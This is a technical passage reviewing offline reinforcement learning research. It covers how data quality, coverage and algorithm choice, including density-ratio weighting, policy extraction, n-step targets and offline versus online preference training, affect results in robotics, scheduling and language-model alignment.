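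Lowering α would be simpler, but Hong and colleagues found it often did worse. A lower α lets the policy depart from the good recorded actions as well as the bad ones.

Earlier methods assign weights to whole runs. One method samples each run in proportion to exp((return − estimated value of its first state) / η), where η is a temperature. If returns range from 0 to 1 and η is 0.1, one run with a return of 1 supplies over 99% of the training samples in a dataset with 99 other runs of the same length and a return of 0. Another method keeps only the runs with the highest returns, such as the top 10%.

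Weighting whole runs can't separate the good and bad parts of the same run. In the example with places A to E, the best route is A to B to E. Giving more weight to the run from A also favors its bad ending at C, and giving more weight to the run that ends at E also favors its start at D. Weighting individual steps can favor just the moves from A to B and from B to E. Hong and colleagues tested this in a grid of four rooms with 1,000 recorded runs, none of which followed the best route. Only density-ratio weighting produced a distribution of steps like the optimal policy's.

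### Results on 72 unbalanced datasets

Hong and colleagues built 32 datasets for four D4RL robots by mixing runs from a random policy with runs from a medium or an expert policy. The medium or expert runs made up 1%, 5%, 10% or 50% of each dataset. Another 32 datasets contained only segments of 10 to 50 steps, so the recordings began in many poses and at many speeds. The last eight had 50,000 steps each, a twentieth of the usual size. The base algorithms were CQL, IQL and TD3+BC, with three training runs per dataset.

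The table gives CQL's scores on Hopper with random and expert data. In the last column, density-ratio weighting starts from the samples that run weighting would select.

| Starting states | Expert share | No weights | Run weighting | Density-ratio weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 1% | 17.5 | 59.6 | 86.1 |
| Similar | 5% | 16.3 | 99.7 | 107.3 |
| Similar | 10% | 14.9 | 109.7 | 109.3 |
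| Similar | 50% | 100.6 | 109.6 | 106.7 |
| Diverse | 1% | 12.0 | 20.0 | 21.1 |
| Diverse | 5% | 5.2 | 10.3 | 60.0 |
| Diverse | 10% | 5.4 | 61.1 | 60.9 |
| Diverse | 50% | 96.8 | 107.4 | 109.2 |

With similar starting states and 10% expert runs, either kind of weighting raised the score from about 15 to about 109. The data did not change, so the whole gain came from the algorithm. With IQL, density-ratio weighting also beat unweighted training on average, but it did not beat the best methods that weight or filter whole runs.

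Diverse starting states made the problem harder, especially for run weighting. A segment that begins with the robot already moving fast can earn a high return under a bad policy, and run weighting then gives more weight to that policy's actions. Subtracting the estimated value of the first state should correct for this, but the estimates come from short recordings and are often inaccurate. Density-ratio weighting did best on average over all 32 datasets of this type with each base algorithm.

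Density-ratio weighting did not do best everywhere. On Walker2d segments with 5% expert data, CQL scored 0.7 with the weighting and 85.3 when trained only on the best runs. The method is also sensitive to its settings, which Hong and colleagues chose by testing policies in the simulator. On Hopper segments with 5% medium data, raising λK from 0.2 to 1.0 lowered CQL's score from 64.7 to 16.2. On the original D4RL datasets, where good runs are more common, weighting made little difference.

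### Penalties that suit only part of the data

Datasets can also cover states unevenly. Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Imbalanced Datasets*, give the example of industrial control, where important adjustments may be rare and nearly optimal, while trivial ones are common and worse.

They built a small version of this problem with four connected rooms. The recorded controller chose the right action 10% of the time near the start and 100% of the time near the goal, so the first room had plenty of data with mostly bad actions, and the last room had a little data with good actions. With a light penalty, CQL got out of the first room but failed in the last one, where its value estimates were poor. With a penalty four times as strong, it succeeded in the last room but copied the bad actions in the first. No single strength worked in both rooms, much as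 Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that no single penalty is best for every bandit.

Sampling the steps with the largest value errors more often is common in online RL, but it made CQL worse on a maze task with unbalanced data. Offline, this resampling changes the apparent behavior policy and, according to Jiang and colleagues, adds to the mismatch that causes bad estimates. Their method combines CQL with nearest-neighbor retrieval so that an agent in a poorly covered state can use recorded experience from similar states.

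### What reweighting cannot add

Weights apply only to steps in the dataset. If no run goes from B to E, every weighted version also lacks that move, so the proof that no algorithm can learn the reward at E still applies.

Giving rare steps more weight has a related limit. If the reward for an action varies with a standard deviation of 1, the average of ten samples has a standard error of about 0.32. Weighting those samples by 50 increases their influence on the policy but does not make the average more accurate. The bandit bound of Rashidinejad and colleagues depends on roughly how many times the best arm appears in the data, which weighting does not change.

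In Hong and colleagues' small datasets of 50,000 steps, no method did better than the random policy when good runs made up only 1% or 5% of the steps, so they reported small-dataset results only for the 10% share. On some datasets 20 times larger, 1% or 5% had been enough for high scores.

How an algorithm uses the weights also matters. OptDICE learns weights from a similar objective and then trains its policy by weighted cloning, but it did worse than CQL and IQL did without any weights.

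### Splitting the algorithm into three parts

When offline RL did worse than imitation, researchers had mostly blamed poor value estimates. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) tested this explanation by separating three possible causes: an inaccurate value function, poor policy extraction (the step that turns a value function into a policy), and a policy that acts badly in new states.

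*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* uses methods that train the value function without involving the policy, so each stage can get its own amount of data. For example, the value function might get ten million steps and the policy only 100,000. For each combination of methods, the paper shows a grid of scores at different amounts of value and policy data. If scores rise only when the policy gets more data, policy learning is limiting performance. The grids cover eight tasks and took 15,488 training runs.

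The value methods were IQL, SARSA (which estimates the value of the behavior policy) and, for tasks with many possible goals, a contrastive method called CRL. Of the three extraction methods, weighted cloning, as in AWR, copies recorded actions and gives more weight to better ones. A constrained policy gradient moves the policy's action in the direction that raises the estimated value, while a BC term keeps it close to the data. Sampling draws several actions from a cloned policy and takes the one with the highest estimated value.

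The table gives average scores over the whole grid. Scores are not comparable between tasks.

| Task | Value method | Weighted cloning | Constrained gradient | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, run (ExORL data) | IQL | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Walker, run (ExORL data) | SARSA | 94 | 193 | 125 |
| Cheetah, run (ExORL data) | IQL | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| Cheetah, run (ExORL data) | SARSA | 78 | 131 | 89 |
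| Kitchen | IQL | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Hopper, medium data | IQL | 53 | 52 | 43 |
| Large maze, one goal | IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Large maze, one goal | SARSA | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On Walker, replacing weighted cloning with the constrained gradient nearly doubled the score, from 99 to 191, while replacing IQL with SARSA changed it by 2 points. The constrained gradient matched or beat weighted cloning in 15 of the 16 combinations of task and value method. The large maze was the exception to the broader pattern, since value learning mattered more there. Its rewards are rare, its recorded runs are long and far from optimal, and SARSA failed there with every extraction method.

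These scores are optimistic because the researchers tuned the extraction setting separately for each cell of each grid. But they did this for all three methods, so tuning is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one on Walker.

### Why weighted cloning wastes good value estimates

Weighted cloning can only blend recorded actions. If the recorded actions in a state are 0.2 and 0.4, it will choose at most 0.4, even if the estimated value keeps rising for larger actions. The constrained policy gradient can go slightly further. On Walker, its actions were more spread out than those of AWR, a form of weighted cloning, whose actions stayed near the center of the range.

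Exponential weights can also let a few steps dominate training. A step with a weight of e^10 counts as much as about 3,000 steps with a weight of e^2. AWR overfitted severely on the smallest maze dataset, which had 100,000 steps, when its preference for high-advantage actions was set high.

A third problem is that the weights are always positive, so training pushes the policy toward even the worst recorded action. If the data contained every action in every state, giving the better ones more weight would lower the probability of the others. But in robot data almost every state is unique, and a large network can memorize the one action recorded in each, which makes weighted cloning come close to ordinary BC.

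SMODICE, DILO and VfO, which imitate without the expert's actions, also extract their policies by weighted cloning, so their scores may understate what the background data allow. VfO learns values only for states, so it cannot simply switch to the constrained gradient, which needs a value for each action.

*Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) also focuses on policy extraction. It keeps an existing algorithm's value learning and studies only how the policy improves.

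### States that the policy reaches by itself

Park and colleagues studied behavior in new states by comparing learned policies' actions with an expert's. They measured the difference in the training states, in recorded states held out from training, and in the states the policy reached when it ran. They then continued training the offline policies online in six D4RL tasks.

In many tasks, two of the three measures stayed flat during online training, which reduced the difference only in the states the policy itself reached. That difference was also the best predictor of the policy's return. Park and colleagues conclude that current algorithms may already do about as well as possible in the states the data cover, and that the remaining loss comes mostly from unfamiliar states.

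A flat error can still be large, however. The policies in this experiment used weighted cloning, which Park and colleagues had found to be the weakest extraction method on several tasks. Some of the remaining error in familiar states may therefore come from the method. Park and colleagues also note that the comparison can be misleading when several actions are equally good.

The researchers next changed the data by adding different amounts of random noise to an expert's actions on two tasks, a four-legged robot moving through a maze and a robot hand turning a pen. More noise lowers the quality of the recordings but spreads them over more states. Performance generally improved with wider coverage, despite the worse actions. The researchers recommend putting coverage ahead of quality when collecting data, particularly around the states that the best policy would visit.

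Some of the loss in unfamiliar states is avoidable without new data. Park and colleagues adjusted each action at test time in the direction that raised its estimated value:

a ← a + β × (gradient of Q(s, a) with respect to a)

This adjustment took one extra line of code, and β sets its size. It improved on IQL in many of eight tasks, often by a wide margin. Another experiment used the same data and algorithm but changed how the maze robot's position was represented, replacing each coordinate with 32 smooth functions of it that contained exactly the same information. A cloned policy matched the expert equally well in recorded states with either version, but it did much better in new states with the transformed inputs.

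### Why the evidence supports both sides

The Walker scores nearly doubled with no change in the data, which supports the view that the algorithm is the main limit. In the noise experiments, data with worse actions gave better policies, which supports the view that coverage is the main limit. These results are compatible because the extraction result compares how well algorithms use the same dataset, while the noise result compares how useful different datasets are to the same algorithm.

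The effects of the algorithm and the data also interact. With small amounts of maze data, weighted cloning did not take full advantage of the wider coverage, while the constrained gradient kept improving as its value function got better. Testing only weighted cloning would therefore have underestimated the benefit of coverage. A test of the extraction methods on narrow data would have missed much of the difference between them. On Hopper's medium data, where the recorded behavior varies little, the methods scored 53 and 52.

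### More of the same data

Collecting more data with an unchanged behavior policy often helps less than expected. In *Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning Evaluation Methodologies*, Sujit, Braga and colleagues (2022) trained seven algorithms on data that grew by one recorded step with each training update. Learning stalled after the algorithms had received 20% to 30% of the full dataset. Most reached about 90% of their final performance with half of the D4RL data. On a second set of tasks, with more complex robots, they kept improving until they had about half of the data.

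The stall does not seem to come from too little training, since doubling the updates per recorded step left performance the same or made it worse. Sujit and colleagues suggest the benchmark data may lack variety. A million steps from a single medium policy contain many near-repetitions, so the last half-million add little coverage.

One test used datasets whose first third came from a random policy, the second from a medium policy and the last from an expert. Most algorithms improved each time the quality rose. On HalfCheetah, CQL scored 93.5 with this mixture, compared with 49.1 on medium data alone. But scores on the same mixture varied widely between algorithms. On Hopper, CQL scored 0.8 and TD3+BC scored 112.4, while on Walker2d, CQL scored 109.7 and TD3+BC scored 8.2.

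*Suboptimal Data Can Bottleneck Scaling* (2023) varied data quantity and quality separately in offline RL and found that quality limits performance even with very large datasets, large networks and a lot of compute. Performance also followed regular scaling laws, so small experiments could predict the results of large ones. This limit applies to the algorithms in the study. In the large Walker grids, changing the extraction method raised performance on the same low-quality data, so a plateau with one algorithm doesn't prove that no algorithm could do better with that data.

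Some offline methods keep improving with more data instead of plateauing early. The Decision Transformer is a network that predicts the next action from the recent history and a desired return. *When Should We Prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports that the Decision Transformer's average Atari score rose 2.5-fold with five times the data, and that it needed more data than CQL to learn a competitive policy.

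### When cloning stops improving

*Offline Behavioral Data Selection* (Lei, Cheng and Tao, 2025) found an even earlier plateau for BC. The experiments used D4RL states but relabeled the actions with a near-expert policy learned by offline RL, so the datasets differed mainly in which states they covered. A random 1% to 5% of the data was enough to reach 90% of full-dataset performance, while image classifiers typically needed about 20%.

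They trace this to a mismatch between the states in the data and the states the expert would visit. More data lower the copying error in the recorded states, but that helps little if the expert rarely goes there. The gap between the error on the data and the error that matters is at most

2 × (distance between the two state distributions) × (largest disagreement in any state)

The distance runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no states in common. If the distance is 0.3 and the policies never disagree by more than 0.5, the measured error can be off by up to 0.3. Expert datasets have the smallest mismatch, and performance on them did take longer to level off. Lower copying error on these datasets also led to clearly better policies.

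The mismatch suggests that choosing the right few examples should work better than choosing at random. Lei and colleagues' selection method favors early steps, because a mistake there can spoil the rest of the run. Among steps at the same point in a run, it prioritizes those with high action values in states that are rare in the data. This method did much better than random selection. Standard selection methods from supervised learning did much worse than random, partly because they treat high-loss examples as important.

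### Long tasks and a billion steps

More data helps least when errors build up over a long task. In 2025, Park and colleagues tested whether such errors explained the plateaus in performance they saw with up to a billion recorded steps. They used a problem called a combination lock, in which an agent must choose the right one of two actions in each of H states, and a wrong choice sends it back to the start. The data cover all states and actions evenly, so missing coverage cannot cause failure and pessimism is unnecessary.

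Ordinary Q-learning updates each value from the estimate one step later. An n-step version adds up n recorded rewards before it uses an estimate:

target = r₁ + γ·r₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹·rₙ + γⁿ · (estimated value n steps later)

In a lock with 4,096 states, information about the goal must pass through about 4,096 updates to reach the start in the ordinary version (n = 1), but only 64 when n = 64. If each update added an error of 0.01, the errors would total about 41 and 0.64. In the experiments, both versions fitted their training targets about equally well, but the ordinary version's estimates were much further from the true values. Its errors grew with distance from the goal, and its performance fell faster as the lock got longer. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all.

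On the four difficult robot tasks, n-step targets often improved a standard method's final performance with the same data, network size and training objective. Shortening the policy's horizon helped on other tasks. On the eight-cube task, only methods whose policy first picks an intermediate goal and then works toward it had any success.

Park and colleagues' method, SHARSA, shortens both horizons. It samples several possible intermediate goals from a cloned policy, picks the one with the highest estimated value, and uses a second cloned policy to reach it. SHARSA and a variant of it were the only methods with meaningful success on all four tasks. Making the network up to 35 times larger, to 591 million parameters, did not solve the tasks, even with eight days of training.

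These tests are controlled evidence for the algorithm's effect because the researchers removed many other difficulties, using exact state variables instead of images and dropping test goals that might require going beyond the data. But no method completely solved all four tasks with a billion steps, and the tests do not establish how much of the remaining shortfall comes from the algorithm.

Shortening the horizon with n-step targets also makes learning depend more on the quality of the recorded behavior, because an n-step target credits an action with the rewards that behavior earned over the next n steps. If the recorded agent made a good choice and then a mistake three steps later, a 64-step target makes the good choice look bad, whereas a one-step target can replace the mistake with a better action. Park and colleagues note that these methods assume nearly optimal behavior within short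 segments, so they may help less when the data is very poor.

### Training on a selected part of the data

Some methods do better when researchers remove data. *Fewer May Be Better* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced ReDOR, which selects whole runs whose weighted gradients add up to nearly the full dataset's gradient, so their combined effect on training is close to that of the full dataset. A run's gradient is the direction in which it would change the value network. ReDOR selects runs in several rounds and considers only those with high returns.

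The table gives scores for IQL on mazes with a simulated four-legged robot. The random subsets are the same size as ReDOR's.

| Maze data | Random subset | Complete dataset | ReDOR subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, one route | 75.1 | 87.5 | 90.7 |
| Medium, play | 59.3 | 71.2 | 80.3 |
| Medium, diverse | 43.6 | 70.0 | 84.9 |
| Large, play | 3.7 | 39.6 | 46.0 |
| Large, diverse | 16.0 | 47.5 | 52.0 |

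A subset contains no information that the complete dataset lacks, so ReDOR's gains over the complete dataset show a weakness in how IQL uses the data. Much of the gain probably comes from the filter on returns, since perfectly matching the full gradient would only reproduce training on the full dataset. Random removal lowered the score in every maze, where the agent has to stitch together parts of different runs and a random cut can remove a part that it needs. The early plateaus on D4RL's walking robots therefore do not mean that 80% of every dataset can be discarded.

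Filtering by return can discard informative failures, like those in the noisy drawer-opening data of Kumar and colleagues. *Learning from the Right Mistakes* (2026) tested when poor data help a policy gradient method that corrects for the difference between the learned and recorded behavior. It found that poor data added useful signal in some mixtures that are common in practice, but that the poor part of replay data from RL agents added none. Replay data are common in offline RL research but rare in real applications, so a filter that works on the usual benchmarks could remove useful failures from a robot company's logs.

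## Evidence from robots, scheduling and language models

An organization that wants to train an agent offline is likely to have data from a simple rule, a machine that works moderately well, or skilled staff, and needs to know which is worth training on. Researchers have tested such choices in factory scheduling, robotics and language-model training.

### Random schedules as training data

In flexible job-shop scheduling, a factory has to complete several jobs. Each job is a fixed sequence of operations, and each operation can run on any of several machines, at different speeds. The aim is to finish the last operation as early as possible. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* trains schedulers offline on simulated problems, using four sources of data:

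- Dispatching rules, such as always choosing the job with the most work left, produced 16 schedules per problem.
- A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines its better schedules, produced 200 per problem.
- A third dataset combined these two.
- Random choices among the allowed moves produced 100 schedules per problem.

The table shows how much longer, in percent, the resulting schedules took than the best known ones, so lower is better. CDQAC is the study's own method, which uses a penalty like CQL's. TD3-AWR combines a version of TD3 with weighted cloning. The last row is for the best schedules that each source produced by itself.

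| Method | Dispatching rules | Genetic algorithm | Both | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 29.1 | 13.9 | 22.4 | 21.9 |
| IQL | 19.9 | 20.7 | 19.2 | 21.3 |
| TD3-AWR | 18.6 | 19.9 | 15.3 | 14.7 |
| CDQAC | 12.3 | 13.1 | 11.3 | 10.7 |
| Best recorded schedules | 14.1 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 28.2 |

CDQAC did best when trained on random schedules, although these were by far the worst of the training schedules. When trained on the genetic algorithm's schedules, it produced worse schedules than the ones it had learned from. That comparison is a little unfair to CDQAC, because its policy built one schedule per problem while the genetic algorithm kept the best of 200. When the policy trained on random schedules built 100 per problem and kept the best, its gap fell to 5.9%, smaller than the genetic algorithm's.

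IQL got its worst results with random data, and BC did best with the genetic algorithm's data, as one would expect of a method that imitates its data. The choice of method mattered more than the choice of data. CDQAC's gap on the random data was 11 points smaller than BC's, while CDQAC's results differed by at most 2.4 points between datasets.

### Why random data worked

The study attributes the result to two properties of scheduling. The first is that the reward matches the goal exactly at every step. If a move extends the schedule's end from hour 40 to hour 43, the reward is −3. These rewards add up to the negative of the schedule's total length, so even a bad schedule shows accurately how much time each move added.

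The other property is that every schedule has the same number of steps, because each operation is scheduled exactly once. A random scheduler therefore always reaches the end, whereas a random policy in Hopper soon falls over. Scheduling also lacks the dead ends that made random logging need so much data in the chain of Xiao and colleagues.

Random data will almost never contain the best schedule. With ten options at each of 50 steps, the chance of producing one particular schedule is 1 in 10^50. But each option has a 1 in 10 chance of being chosen in any state the scheduler reaches, so the data can contain many good moves that a value-based method can combine.

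The researchers tested the explanation by removing each property in turn on problems with ten jobs and five machines. In one test, every recorded run had a 10% chance of stopping at each step, so only about one in 200 runs of 50 steps would reach the end. CDQAC's gap with random data rose from 11.6% to 39.1%, the worst of the four sources. In another, every negative reward became −1, so the reward no longer showed how bad each move was. The gap was then 20.5% with random data and 17.6% with the genetic algorithm's data. Giving the reward only at the end did less harm but also removed the advantage of random data.

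In the unmodified version of these small problems, though, the four sources gave gaps between 11.6% and 11.9%, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. The tests show convincingly that random data perform worse when the two properties are missing, but the evidence that they perform better when both are present comes mostly from the larger problems.

### A control for coverage

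CDQAC might work well with uniformly random actions regardless of their coverage. To check, the researchers made new datasets in which dispatching rules chose most of the moves and 10% or 20% were random. They used these datasets alone or added them to the genetic algorithm's data. They measured coverage as SACo, relative to the data from dispatching rules.

| Data | Coverage | CDQAC's gap (%) |
|---|---|---|
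| Dispatching rules | 1.0 | 12.3 |
| Genetic algorithm | 3.0 | 13.1 |
| Both | 4.0 | 11.3 |
| Rules with 10% random moves | 6.8 | 11.0 |
| Rules with 20% random moves | 7.4 | 10.9 |
| Random | 7.7 | 10.7 |
| Genetic algorithm, and rules with 10% random moves | 7.8 | 10.8 |
| Genetic algorithm, and rules with 20% random moves | 8.4 | 10.5 |

The gap shrank almost steadily as coverage grew, with a rank correlation of −0.95. The average quality of the schedules was almost unrelated to the gap. Data from mostly sensible moves worked as well as data from random moves when coverage was similar.

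The datasets also differ in size. The random dataset has 6.25 times as many schedules as the one from dispatching rules and 7.7 times as many distinct pairs, which is only about 1.2 times as many distinct pairs per schedule. Some of the apparent effect of random behavior therefore comes from having more schedules. Size doesn't explain everything, because the genetic algorithm's dataset was twice as large as the random one but had less than half its coverage and led to worse results.

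With random data, removing CDQAC's pessimistic penalty increased the gap by only 2.5% of its value. This fits Yarats and colleagues' finding that broad data make pessimism less necessary. Delaying policy updates mattered much more. CDQAC updates its policy once for every four updates of its value function, and without that delay the gap grew by 54% on average and more than doubled on the largest problems.

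### Pooling data from sixteen robots

Robot data are expensive to collect, so researchers often train one network on recordings from many robots. *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (Abe, Osa and colleagues, 2026) does this in simulation with nine four-legged robots, six two-legged robots and one six-legged robot. Each dataset contains a million steps of walking data per robot, collected with an online RL algorithm. The "70% poor" data combine 700,000 steps per robot from early in training with 300,000 from late in training. The scores are average returns over all 16 robots.

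| Data | BC | IQL | IQL with grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, forward | 63.3 | 63.4 | 63.5 |
| Expert, backward | 67.2 | 67.1 | 67.2 |
| Replay, forward | 49.7 | 54.6 | 54.6 |
| Replay, backward | 42.9 | 51.9 | 57.6 |
| 70% poor, forward | 30.5 | 36.6 | 51.2 |
| 70% poor, backward | 41.4 | 38.7 | 49.6 |

As in the single-robot benchmarks, offline RL did no better than BC on expert data but usually did better on mixed data. The exception is the last row, where BC beat plain IQL on data that differed from the row above only in walking direction.

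Pooling data across robots had very uneven effects. With the 70% poor forward data, IQL scored 13.8 on the four-legged Go2 when trained on that robot's data alone and 52.4 when trained on all the robots' data. On the two-legged robots, its score fell from 54.5 to 6.0 for H1 and from 78.9 to 0.9 for G1. Pooling keeps all of a robot's own data, so the losses must come from how the algorithm used the combined dataset. With expert data, pooling made almost no difference to any robot.

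Abe and colleagues attribute the losses to conflicting updates. Each robot's data push the shared network's weights in some direction, and updates in opposing directions partly cancel. Conflicts became more frequent as the share of poor data and the variety of robots grew. Robots whose updates agreed more with the others' tended to gain more from pooling, with a correlation of 0.82 across only six robots.

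Their remedy is to sort the robots into groups with similar bodies and update the policy for one group at a time. In a separate test on the 70% poor forward data, this raised IQL's score from 37.6 to 52.0. Grouping also makes the policy update more often. With the same number of updates but no groups, IQL reached 44.2, so nearly half of the gain came from the extra updates. Grouping by number of legs did worse than no grouping.

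The quality labels did not predict how well individual robots did. When IQL trained on each robot separately, Talos, Cassie and the six-legged robot scored between 1 and 4 on the 70% poor data and between 74 and 109 on the expert data, even though the poor data included 300,000 late steps. Three small robots scored higher on the poor data than on the expert data, including OP3, which scored 102.6 on the poor data and 89.3 on the expert data.

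### Real robots that practice

The robotics company Physical Intelligence trained real two-armed robots partly on their own attempts at tasks (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025, *π\*0.6*). The researchers started from a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The company had pretrained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robots. For each new task, the researchers trained the model on human demonstrations, let the robot attempt the task, added those attempts to the dataset and retrained. People marked each attempt as a success or failure. In some attempts, an operator took control to correct a mistake, much as the expert does in DAgger.

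A value function learns to estimate how many steps remain until the robot succeeds, with a large penalty for failure. Suppose it estimates 100 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it estimates 30. The robot is 20 steps ahead of the first estimate, so its actions during that time have an advantage of 20. Each action gets a positive label if its advantage is above a threshold, and human corrections always get one. The policy trains on all the data with these labels, and in use it always receives the positive label, so it can learn from failed attempts without copying them.

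| Task | Data added after the demonstrations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | Two rounds of 300 own attempts | 50% more items per hour, over 90% success |
| Fold one T-shirt with the collar facing up | Two rounds of 600 own attempts | 97% success |
| Assemble boxes | Two rounds of 600 own attempts and 360 with corrections | Twice as many boxes per hour |
| Make espresso, fold varied laundry | Own attempts and corrections | Over twice as many successes per hour, about half the failures |

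The first two rows are good evidence that a robot can improve from its own attempts without further demonstrations or corrections. With T-shirts and shorts, the first round brought most of the gain in success, and the second mainly made the robot faster. Huang and colleagues saw a similar early jump when their real robot practiced assembling a lampshade. Box assembly took longer to improve, and the number of boxes assembled per hour fell after the first round before it doubled.

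The contribution of human corrections is less clear, because the main experiments never add corrections and the robot's own attempts to the training data separately for the same task. Amin and colleagues argue that corrections help the robot avoid large mistakes, and that its own attempts improve details such as speed, which an operator can do little to change by stepping in briefly. Their explanation is plausible, but the results don't measure it.

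They also gave the T-shirt data to two other training methods. Weighted cloning reached a reasonable success rate but produced a much slower robot, and PPO, a policy-gradient method, also did poorly. Both struggled to improve on the policy trained before the robot made its own attempts. The two methods started from a model pretrained without advantage labels, which may explain some of the difference. Still, the new data alone did not guarantee an improvement.

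### Fixed and fresh data for language models

Developers also train language models on human preferences. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to produce responses like the preferred one. Offline methods train directly on a fixed set of these comparisons. Online methods use the comparisons to train a preference model that predicts people's choices, then train the language model on new responses that it generates throughout training and the preference model compares. In RL terms, the prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and each episode has one step, so errors can't build up over a long horizon.

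Online and offline alignment methods start from the same human judgments, but Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* that the online method did better on four datasets covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. They compared models that had moved equally far from their starting point, because performance first rises and then falls as a model moves further away. Their language models had 770 million parameters, and a much larger preference model replaced human raters.

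One experiment tested coverage by saving every pair of responses from an online run, shuffling the pairs and training a new model on them offline. Although the new model was trained on the same data as the online one, overall it did little better than a model trained on the original fixed dataset. The order of the pairs mattered, because training on them in their original order reproduced the online run, though a small amount of shuffling did no harm. The general chat data were probably an exception, since the shuffled pairs brought the offline model close to the online one there.

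In a test of data quality, the final online model wrote both responses in every pair. The large preference model labeled the pairs, so the labels were better than those the online method had used. The offline model trained on these pairs improved only slightly on its starting point and stayed far below the online model that wrote them.

The training objective helps to explain this. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common offline method, minimizes

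−log σ( β × [ log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l)) ] )

where π(w) and π(l) are the probabilities that the model gives to the winning and losing responses, π₀ is the starting model, β is a constant, and σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. Tang and colleagues mainly used a close relative of this objective. Only the difference between the two logarithms matters. If the first rises by 2 and the second stays the same, the difference is 2. If the first falls by 1 and the second falls by 3, the difference is also 2, but the model is now less likely to write the better response.

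Tang and colleagues found that the probability of the winning responses fell during training, most sharply with the offline method. The lost probability has to go to other responses, and the fixed data may contain no information about those. An online model would soon generate them and get feedback on how they compare. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that DPO can train on responses from any model, but that no theory guarantees that lowering its loss raises the expected reward.

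### What is left of the coverage explanation

The shuffled pairs are a problem for the claim that coverage sets the limit. They included responses from the strong final model, so the fixed data covered good behavior, but the offline method still could not learn it. In Fujimoto and colleagues' experiment, the agent that did not choose the actions failed in much the same way.

When Tang and colleagues changed the objective to train only on the winning response of each pair, the offline model trained on shuffled data matched the online version of the same method. How well lack of coverage explained the results therefore depended on the training objective. Larger models, with up to 11 billion parameters, also narrowed the gap between shuffled and online training on two of three datasets.

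Tang and colleagues also varied which models wrote the responses. Pairs worked much better when at least one response came from the starting model than when both came from models further along in training. Coverage seems to be useful when it includes responses the learner is likely to write. The pairs from the later models were high in quality but had poor coverage in this sense, since they contained hardly anything the starting model would have written.

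Later work supports a partial role for coverage. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) accepts the theoretical result that offline preference methods need better coverage than online ones, but argues that this doesn't explain the whole gap between them. Part of the gap remained even when both used the same method for keeping the model close to its starting point. Coverage can also improve during training, though not with a fixed dataset. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that, with large enough batches, each update produces a model whose own responses cover the target better, which makes the next update more accurate.

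Training on fresh responses requires a judge throughout, which is expensive, so some developers have the starting model generate a large batch in advance. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) mixes pairs of these responses into existing data. *OffSeeker* (2026) uses about 21,000 pairs to train research agents. The starting model attempts each task several times, and another language model scores the attempts. This is the method that worked best for Tang and colleagues, although the data still become outdated as the model changes.

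### When datasets differ in several ways at once

Tang and colleagues could hold the responses constant because they generated them. Comparisons between published methods often lack that control, as in offline RL for teams of agents. *Putting Data at the Centre of Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reviews 13 papers, all of which use simulated tasks. In ten of them, the researchers generated at least some of their own data, and only three reported how much the returns varied. One group's "medium" data can differ greatly from another's, so a new method may appear to beat an older one because it had easier data.

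For example, the same algorithm got different results on the review's two datasets with matching returns. Both are public datasets labeled "medium" from a StarCraft battle in which five soldiers fight six. The researchers cut both to about 140,000 steps with an average return of 12.05. In one dataset, 83% of the combinations of state and joint action were distinct, compared with only 10% in the other.

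The review also calculated how scores correlate with properties of the data in three public collections of StarCraft datasets. The table gives rank correlations for the two algorithms that other researchers had tested on all three collections: MACQL, a multi-agent version of CQL, and MAICQ, another pessimistic method.

| Collection | Average return, MACQL | Average return, MAICQ | Coverage, MACQL | Coverage, MAICQ |
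|---|---|---|---|---|
| OG-MARL | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| CFCQL | 0.33 | 0.03 | −0.11 | −0.26 |
| OMIGA | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| All three | 0.18 | 0.18 | −0.21 | −0.32 |

Coverage appears to help performance in two collections and to hurt it in the third and in the combined data. Average return is strongly related to performance in OMIGA but barely related to it in the combined data, because both algorithms did poorly on OMIGA's small datasets, which hides the effect of quality. In the combined data, dataset size has the highest correlation with performance, at 0.48 for MACQL and 0.44 for MAICQ.

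Some of the differences in coverage come from how it is measured. OMIGA's version of the game uses up to four times as many numbers to describe each situation, so almost every recorded pair is unique and its coverage score is close to 1. The same battles would have scored lower if they had been described with fewer numbers.

Datasets from real machines are harder to match for comparison than StarCraft records. When the robots at Physical Intelligence practiced, their datasets grew, gained failures and reached new states at the same time. None of the main comparisons gave the robots an equal number of extra human demonstrations. The results support letting those robots practice on those tasks, but they can't establish whether the gain came from wider coverage, the information in the failures or simply more data. Cutting two logs to the same size and average return, as the review did, removes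 some differences between them, but not unrecorded ones such as operator skill or machine wear.
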